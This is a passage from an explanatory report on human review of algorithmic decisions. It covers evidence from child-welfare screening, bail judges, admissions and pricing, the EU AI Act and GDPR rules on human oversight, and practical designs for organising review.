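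However, the screeners may not have known they were correcting anything. A screener who read the family's history, formed an opinion and gave the score some weight would produce the same pattern without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score, but add that this might instead have discouraged them from opening the original records.

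Most of the errors were small. Screeners were less good at correcting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later version of the study, confirmed that screeners corrected underestimated risks. It also found a slight automation bias in cases where screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

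The recalculated scores also have a weakness, because a family's record can change after the call, for example if an investigator identifies a different abuser. Some scores may look too low only because an investigation later turned up new information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

Screeners also treated Black and white children more equally than the tool alone would have. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which the gap between the two groups' investigation rates was 9% with the screeners' decisions and 20% with the tool's. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the main finding with updated data. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the screeners' decisions were more accurate.

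#### A trial that measured harm to children

The Allegheny study can't show whether screener and tool together made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this with a similar tool at another child protection agency. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided within minutes whether to investigate. They could also consult a risk score for a randomly chosen part of the 4,681 cases.

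Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to related information, such as recent changes in a family with a troubled history. The reduction didn't come from investigating more families, or more of the children with high scores.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. That comparison is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions.

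### Judges who override the algorithm

Averages for a whole office can hide large differences between reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law directs the judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

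Each judge receives a report with an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

#### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be more lenient. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 10 of those would have committed misconduct, the judge did worse than the algorithm.

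The judge may have detained some of the algorithm's 80, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, calls this the selective label problem. It resembles censored demand, because detention hides how a defendant would have behaved, much as a stockout hides further demand. Researchers can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have had good reasons for the detentions that aren't in the data.

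Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to get around this. Among defendants arrested at about the same time, chance largely determined who came before which judge, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80%, of whom 12% commit misconduct, and another releases 90%, of whom 13% do. Drawing a line through these two points and extending it to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the whole group. The researchers fitted such lines to the results of all the judges, using a series of risk scores as cutoffs.

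The result assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, which is fairly safe here because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Without random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

#### How the judges did

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

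Of the defendants judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. The estimate is too uncertain to establish that judges detained the lower-risk defendants, but it provides no evidence that they were good at identifying the higher-risk ones.

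The judges may have cared more about preventing violence than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. By this measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crimes.

The 90% figure isn't necessarily typical of judges everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which another pretrial tool made more classification errors than judges did without it. They also report that, in the first randomized trial of such a tool in court, seeing its recommendations did not significantly change judges' error rates. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of that trial covered only one judge.

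#### What set the better judges apart

The differences between judges persisted over time, so luck alone doesn't explain them. Judges who were predicted, from the first half of the data, to be 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained those the researchers could class as worse than the algorithm with at least 90% probability. The stronger group contained the rest, so it probably included some who also did worse than the algorithm. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

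Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records, so a court that monitored only override rates would have missed the difference between them. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

The researchers also modeled the habits of the stronger and weaker judges separately, using only information that the algorithm had. The two models did about equally well. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they used private information well. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have improved by applying their usual standards more consistently. Van Donselaar and colleagues' rule similarly outperformed the supermarket managers it had learned from.

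The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave less weight to warnings in the report that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim or witness.

The weaker judges also overreacted to other people's crimes. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate barely changed. A shop employee who cuts strawberry orders for weeks after one bad forecast is making a similar mistake, but with more reason, because the bad forecast was for the same product.

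In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. These answers fit the court data, but the sample is small and judges may not know what influences their decisions.

### Admissions readers with two possible scores

The judges' risk scores all came from one algorithm. In a field experiment at a selective American university, Lee and colleagues prepared two scores for each applicant and randomly chose which one the admissions readers saw. The experiment covered 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle.

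The scores came from two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. One was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. They were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Neither score was known to be wrong, so the experiment tested whether an arbitrary choice between two reasonable models would affect who got in.

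Readers admitted more of the applicants with high scores. This could be because readers relied on the scores, or because strong applicants tend to get high scores and would often have been admitted anyway. The random choice of model separates these explanations because it gives otherwise similar applicants different scores.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing readers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, as it should have if readers were following the score.

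A small effect can matter, though, when so few applicants get in. Readers admitted about 40 of every 1,000 of these applicants when they saw the lower score and 44 when they saw the higher one. Allowing for chance, the second figure could be anywhere from about 37 to 50. The experiment rules out a large effect on the whole pool, but not a 25% increase in these applicants' chances of admission.

Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether readers ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences. If readers ignored them, the university got little benefit from the model but was also little affected by its errors. The experiment had no correct decisions to compare the readers' choices with, so it doesn't show that they chose well.

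The form of the advice may explain part of the result. The university presented the score as a rough signal for directing attention and never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone. A recommendation can have more influence. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased bail judges' lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because the judge can point to it if things go wrong.

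Judges' behavior around elections is further evidence that they care about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often but did not improve their decisions about when to follow it.

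### Evidence, feedback and time

All three groups had information the software didn't use, but some groups' information was more useful for checking a score. The Allegheny screeners could look up the family history the tool had got wrong. Admissions readers had essays and recommendation letters, which could change their opinion of an applicant but couldn't show which of two reasonable scores was right. The judges' reports mixed useful warnings with details that predicted little, and most judges didn't separate the two well. The extra information made correction possible, but its value depended on the reviewer's skill.

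All three groups got incomplete feedback. A screener could in principle learn what investigators found, but would hear about a family the county hadn't investigated only if someone reported it again. A university can follow the students it admits but can't see how rejected applicants would have done there. Judges never see what detained defendants would have done, and when a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the case. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular information about released defendants who later committed misconduct. That information would also need to cover released defendants who caused no trouble, or it might encourage the same overreaction that a single violent arrest does.

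Time per case is a weaker explanation for the differences. The judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The teams in Grimon and Mills's study also had only minutes, yet their decisions improved when they had the score. One person looked up records while another took notes. De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect the records helped the Allegheny screeners. The admissions readers were under pressure from a growing number of applications but still didn't follow the scores mechanically. More time would help the weaker judges only if they spent it on information that predicts misconduct.

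## What European law requires of a human reviewer

European law requires that people be able to overrule software in many decisions of this kind, even though most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out how the makers and users of certain AI systems must prepare for human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own.

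### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's main rule on human review, Article 14, applies only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its maker intends it for a use listed in the act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive. It covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the courts, but only specific uses within each. It includes software that helps decide university admissions and software that assesses whether a particular person will reoffend. For health insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing but not the handling of claims, so a private European insurer's copy of Cigna's system might fall outside it.

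Stock ordering and demand forecasting aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The closest entry is for safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Even there, the Commission's draft excludes software that only improves efficiency or cost, and it gives predicting the load on a digital network as an example. A forecast of strawberry sales is even further from a safety function. Article 14 therefore doesn't stop a supermarket from sending out its orders without review or letting staff change every one. A separate AI system that rated planners on their overrides could be treated differently, because the list includes some tools for evaluating workers.

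One duty does apply to shops whose forecasting software counts as AI. They must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A sensible first step would be to teach staff why the software proposes larger orders after a stockout.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being classed as high-risk. The Commission reasons in its draft that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. But the act exempts some systems whose use is on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider (the company that develops the system) makes this assessment itself.

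Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the exemption leaves a gap. A tool meant only to support a person's decision may in practice determine it if the person stops checking. Yet if the provider concludes that the tool is exempt, Article 14's protection against this problem doesn't apply. The gap is limited because systems that profile people can't use the exemption, and most risk scores for individuals involve profiling. The European Commission's reading could also change. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

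### When the duties begin

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems for a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems covered by product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
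| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Under the last row, a provider that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell further copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as it never changes the design significantly. Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14, so there is no record of whether it improves review.

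### What a reviewer must be able to do

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
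- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

For a recruiter whose software ranks applicants, this could mean knowing that the software handles career breaks badly, seeing what a ranking is based on, and being free to interview the person it ranked last. If the software began giving everyone the same rank, the recruiter should be able to notice the problem and switch the software off.

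The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to correct the software, but not that they do it well. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors they must catch. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a reviewer whose changes made a system less accurate wouldn't automatically put anyone in breach.

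Providers cannot control everything a reviewer needs, so Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The EDPS lists the belief that reviewers have this authority in practice as a flawed assumption. From 2014 to 2019, software at Poland's employment services sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An override button would have met part of Article 14, but it would not have helped these advisers much.

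### Who must counter automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, not algorithm aversion, and the drafting history contains no explanation for this.

This one-sidedness could affect how providers design their systems. A provider could reduce overreliance by displaying a warning beside every output, but reviewers might then reject more good outputs, to the detriment of the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, even if that means accepting some human error.

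Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to meet the duty by just adding a paragraph to the manual. Awareness alone may achieve little. In Feiler's research on hidden demand, people misjudged censored data even when they knew it was censored. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must find out whether their measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

The law puts this duty on the provider, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions. If a bank gives each employee 200 loan applications a day, a better warning on the screen won't give them time to read the files. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as requiring deployers to counter the bias too, wherever they control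 its causes. That is the more sensible reading, but the article doesn't state it explicitly.

### Why automation bias is hard to prove

A court case usually concerns one or a few decisions, and even an attentive reviewer can miss an error. Suppose one reviewer in ten approves outputs without reading them and misses 90% of errors, while the others miss 20%. If all we know is that a reviewer missed one error, there is about a 33% chance that they approve outputs without reading them. If the records contain three equally visible errors and the reviewer missed all three, the chance is about 91%.

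Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would be more direct, but they think it would probably cost too much.

A court may also be unable to establish what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats hiring software as unfair if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men, and an employee approves the list. By the provider's standard, the employee has missed a warning. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so the employee could reasonably have seen no unfairness. EU discrimination law wouldn't settle the question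 by applying the 80% threshold, because it has relied more on context than on statistics.

### When a human step is too thin to count

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic loan refusal is a typical example. The article doesn't cover an order for strawberries, because that isn't a decision about a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

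The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a human step. If a click on each refusal were enough, they could avoid the article with almost no effort. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Cigna doctors' batch signatures would not meet this standard. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is still unclear how much involvement is enough, and that outsiders can hardly ever prove whether a person really made a decision.

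#### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. It explained in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because lenders did.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection. The bank couldn't have explained the score, and SCHUFA, the agency that calculated it, would have had no duty to explain it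 under the rules on automated decisions.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the judgment, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how far the score determined it, even if someone at the bank had the power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if its employees were well trained, knew about automation bias and could override the score, but followed it almost every time.

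However, frequent agreement doesn't prove that the score determined the result, because the employees might have refused the same applicants without it. The bank's ordinary records can't show whether they would have, and the Court didn't say what rate of agreement would be too high.

The EDPS paper suggests that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and add effective oversight. This is practical advice, not a legal interpretation. A bank that disagreed with the presumption could test it by having employees record their own judgement of some applications before they see the score.

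### Green's objection to oversight rules

The American researcher Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. If people can't, the rule gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

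The EDPS describes a similar pattern with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its makers assumed that doctors would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS also warns against making reviewers scapegoats. If someone misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts, as well as why the person didn't respond. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

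Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human review the agency plans. The public would then have to be able to examine and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The Allegheny screeners corrected many faulty scores, and children in Grimon and Mills's trial suffered fewer injuries when staff could see a risk score. But these successes don't show that review will work elsewhere. They also support his demand for evidence, since Allegheny County learned how its screeners handled wrong scores only because the software happened to fail.

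Reviewers may also fail to protect the rights that Article 14 is meant to secure. The EDPS cites an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

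Green's proposal is demanding because good evidence usually requires a trial with the actual reviewers. Requiring a trial is reasonable for a system that affects who goes to jail or which families the authorities investigate, but a small office that uses software to sort its letters couldn't justify the expense.

### Authority, contestability and a responsible person

Defenders of human review can accept much of this evidence and still want the duty, because accuracy isn't its only purpose.

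Their first reason is that a defendant is entitled to a decision from someone with the legal authority to make it, which software lacks. Legal decisions also can't always be checked against a correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the outcome of one legal procedure can only be assessed through another, such as an appeal. This argument is strongest for questions of guilt or fairness and weaker for bail, where part of the judge's task is to predict whether a defendant will return to court, and researchers can measure how well judges do that.

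People also need to be able to contest a decision. An applicant whom a bank refuses a loan may know that the debt on file belongs to someone with the same name. A reviewer can listen, look at the evidence and change the decision, even if reviewers don't improve the average result across all applications. The bank could automate its first decisions and offer a proper review to anyone who objects, rather than have a person examine every output. But few people may object, as Cigna expected with its denials.

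Finally, someone should have to answer for the result. The applicant, a superior or a court can question a named official who must give reasons. This accountability can justify review that leaves accuracy unchanged, and perhaps review that lowers it slightly, although the extra wrong decisions harm the people who receive them. It can't justify rubber-stamping, because an employee who lacks the time or authority to disagree can't honestly give reasons for the decision. In that case, the managers who set the workload and chose the software should answer for it instead.

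## Ways of organising review and what tests of them found

Where the law doesn't require a person to check every output, an organisation can decide which ones are worth checking. The expected value of reviewing one output is

value = *p* × *d* × *L* − *t* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer then corrects it, *L* is the loss this avoids, and *t* is the cost of the reviewer's time. The last term is the harm from unnecessary changes, where *f* is the chance that the reviewer changes a correct output and *H* is the resulting loss.

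Suppose a shop's software gets 10% of its orders wrong. An employee who checks them corrects 40% of the bad orders but spoils 10% of the good ones. Each check takes a minute, which costs 40 cents. A bad steak order costs the shop $60, and spoiling a good one costs $15. For tinned tomatoes, the figures are $6 and $1.50.

| Per order reviewed | Steak | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from corrected errors | +$2.40 | +$0.24 |
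| Reviewer's time | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| Harm to correct orders | −$1.35 | −$0.14 |
| Net value | +$0.65 | −$0.30 |

With these figures, reviewing steak orders is profitable if the software gets more than about 7% of them wrong, while the threshold for tomatoes is about 22%. The reviewer's skill matters as much as the margin. If the employee spoiled 15% of the good steak orders instead of 10%, the shop would lose about 2 cents on each review. These calculations are consistent with the results at the car-parts chain, where a few high-margin products produced nearly all the benefit of review.

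Most companies don't know *d* or *f* for their own staff, so they would have to test their reviewers before doing this calculation. They can also change the review so that it takes less time, catches more errors or spoils fewer good outputs.

### Limits set in advance

A cap on what the software can recommend takes almost no reviewer time. For example, a shop might cap strawberry orders at 80 punnets and let any smaller order through unchanged. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station where the software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager sets a cap of $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80, so the price becomes $5.00.

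A cap that is never below the best decision does no harm, because it blocks only numbers that are too high. But a very high cap rarely blocks anything, and a lower one that stops more errors also blocks some good decisions.

The algorithm usually improves as it collects data, while the cap stays the same. Suppose daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the algorithm forecasts by averaging past demand, and an employee has capped the forecast at 95. After four days, the algorithm's mean squared error is 100, and the cap reduces it to about 66. After 100 days, the algorithm's error is 4, and the cap raises it to about 25. Chen and colleagues show that a fixed cap usually does not help once an algorithm has enough data to get close to the best decision.

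They identify three situations in which more data doesn't solve the problem and a cap can still help.

**The software lacks some information.** If two shops tend to raise their prices together, neither loses many customers. Without data on the rival's prices, the software will underestimate how much a price increase reduces sales. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 2*p* + *q* backpacks a day, where *p* is its own price in dollars and *q* is the rival's. If past prices at both shops averaged $40 and had a correlation of 0.5, the software will eventually recommend $40. When the rival charges $35, matching that price raises daily revenue from $2,200 to $2,275. But when the rival charges $15, matching lowers revenue from $1,400 to $1,275.

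The software may use the wrong model, such as one in which sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, when in fact they collapse above $50. A manager can keep the price within the range that has earned the most without needing a model.

The data contain errors. If a shop sells 40 punnets a day for 30 days but someone records one day's sales as 4,000, the average rises to 172. A cap of 80 limits the effect of this error.

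These results are mathematical, so they don't show how well real managers choose caps. Chen and colleagues derive the detailed conditions for simple algorithms based on linear regression. A cap of 80 punnets would also block a justified order of 120 for a street festival, so an employee needs some way to lift the cap.

### Blocking weak overrides at Zalando

A company can also limit how reviewers override the algorithm. The online fashion retailer Zalando tested this on its category managers, who can override the discounts its pricing algorithm sets. The managers can only lower a price, and they must choose one discount per product for all countries, while the algorithm sets one for each country. Pricing managers then approve the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, not whether each price makes sense.

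Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report two field experiments in which Zalando blocked randomly chosen overrides by managers and used the algorithm's price instead. The researchers ranked the overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, a measure the company already had. To limit risk, the first experiment covered only the lower-ranked half of the overrides. It lasted 15 days and included about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The second lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, regardless of how their overrides ranked. The table shows the results.

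| Overrides blocked | Change in sales | Change in profit | Standard error of profit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half, first experiment | −65% | +237% | 30 points |
| Lower half, second experiment | −27% | +11% | 10 points |
| Upper half, second experiment | −50% | −32% | 11 points |
| All, second experiment | −39% | −13% | 9 points |

Blocking every override had no clear effect on profit overall. The upper half of the overrides earned money, and blocking them cut profit by about a third. Blocking the lower half raised profit by 237% in the first experiment, but in the second the gain was small and could be chance. The 237% makes the gain look larger than it was, because these products earned little profit to begin with, and some were losing money.

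Managers sometimes discount a product because Zalando has bought too much of it, and blocking the discount leaves more of it in the warehouse. Both experiments were short, and two weeks of data can't show what the company later earned on those clothes.

Huelden and colleagues suggest that the weak overrides come partly from overconfidence and partly from using one discount everywhere. Prices did vary more between countries when Zalando blocked the overrides. They attribute the good overrides to Zalando's limits on the algorithm, such as how far a price can move in a week. Managers who know the product can go beyond those limits and use the margin prediction to check their judgement. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

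The ranking has a weakness as a permanent filter because it relies on the software's own predictions. If a manager knows that a style of boot has gone out of fashion but the software's predictions don't reflect it, the software may rank a sensible discount low. Zalando could guard against this by letting a random sample of low-ranked overrides through and measuring the profit. The supermarket rule against cutting orders after a stockout would avoid this problem because it depends on a recorded event rather than a forecast.

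### Sending each case to the person or the software

Blocking an override wastes the time the manager spent on it. A company could instead decide beforehand which cases a person should handle.

*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* describes a test at an aluminium retailer whose salespeople quote a price for each order. The researchers trained a separate model on each salesperson's usual pricing. In a field experiment, showing salespeople the price from their own model raised profit on those quotes by 11%. The models lacked the salespeople's private information but applied their pricing habits more consistently than they did themselves. Greater consistency could also have improved the weaker bail judges' decisions.

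The models priced most quotes more profitably than the salespeople did, but the salespeople did better on unusual or complex ones. The researchers therefore propose using another model to assign each quote to a pricing model or a salesperson, whichever is likely to price it better. The evidence for this proposal comes from calculations with past data, so it is weaker than the evidence for the 11% gain.

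Ordinary cases can also be worth sending to a person. To look for products where its staff have information the software lacks, a company can compare cases that the software can't tell apart. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 for each of 50 products, and a planner raises half of the forecasts and lowers the rest. If the products with raised forecasts sell more than the others, the planner has useful information about that kind of product. If both halves sell about the same, the company can probably stop asking the planner to review them.

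### Recording a judgement first

An organisation can have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's output. A recruiter, for example, would decide whether to interview an applicant and only then see the software's recommendation. This makes it harder to approve recommendations without thinking, and the organisation can later tell from the record whether reviewers agreed with the software or deferred to it.

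*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and other forms of "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but they mainly helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking. People also tended to perform better with the systems they liked and trusted less. If a company lets its staff choose the review screen they like best, they might therefore catch fewer errors.

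Reducing overreliance isn't enough if people then reject good advice, as they often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Asking reviewers to make their own judgement first suits decisions where accepting a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a right one.

It also takes time. If an employee needs 20 seconds to write down an estimate, 3,000 products would take almost 17 hours. A random sample of 100 would take about half an hour and still show how often the employee and the software disagree.

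### Explanations

Romeo and Conti reviewed studies with almost 20,000 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Making more effort to verify outputs reduced complacency, so Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to check for themselves. They left out preprints and conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, but their conclusion is consistent with the comparisons that Fok and Weld collected.

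Suppose an employee reads on a screen that the software ordered 40 punnets because Saturdays are busy. The same explanation would fit an order for 60, so it doesn't help the employee judge the number. A message that the forecast uses sales, prices and weather but not local events would be more useful. The employee still couldn't tell whether 40 is right, but would know to adjust the order for a festival advertised on local posters and not for sunny weather, which the forecast already includes.

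An experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* supports this second kind of message. Telling participants which information the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm worked. A list of inputs takes little work to produce and doesn't need rewriting for every product, but it won't help a reviewer who has no information the algorithm lacks.

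### Asking only for what the software doesn't know

That experiment also tested a way to stop people from averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's. Suppose the software forecasts 100 loaves, and an employee who knows about a festival correctly predicts 140. Averaging gives 120, which makes only half of the needed correction. The next day there is no festival, the software correctly forecasts 100 and the employee guesses 110. Averaging gives 105, which is less accurate than the software's forecast. Prediction error fell by 34% when participants were steered away from averaging and towards changing the forecast only for information that only they had.

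This is in tension with asking employees to record their own judgement first. An employee who has written down 110 may want to choose a number between that and the software's forecast, even with no reason to think the forecast is wrong. Yes-or-no decisions don't allow such a compromise. For quantities, it seems better to ask employees how much the forecast should change, and why, than to ask them for a complete forecast.

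*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* explains why the wording of the question matters. A person who makes a complete forecast has to estimate ordinary demand as well as the effect of the festival, and people estimate ordinary demand inconsistently. Given the same figures, they might put it at 90 one day and 115 another. If they report only a total of 130, the algorithm can't separate the festival's effect from their estimate of ordinary demand. If they instead report "add 30" for the festival, their inconsistency about ordinary demand doesn't enter the forecast.

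The theory predicts that the two questions will work equally well for people who are perfectly consistent. Asking for an adjustment should help more when people handle the shared data erratically, and less when they are erratic about the private information. For example, an employee who has no idea whether a festival will add 10 loaves to sales or 60 will estimate this poorly whichever question the company asks. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

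Software can also learn how much weight to give human judgement. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) propose human-guided learning, in which an algorithm trains on human judgements and repeatedly adjusts how it weights them against the model's predictions. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast, correcting their adjustments statistically, averaging the human and model forecasts, or giving the human forecast to the model as an input. It did about as well as a related method, integrative judgement learning, and better in some circumstances.

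The same people's knowledge can therefore be more or less useful depending on how a company combines it with the software. The drawback is that the company needs a record of past judgements and results to train on. It also has to notice when that record no longer applies, for example after a new planner replaces an experienced one.

### What made Zara's managers follow recommendations

None of these methods helps much if people ignore the software out of habit. At the fashion chain Zara, managers set clearance prices for each country. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, software that recommended markdowns raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software once it was available everywhere. In the winter 2010 sales, they followed 61% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% where franchisees ran them.

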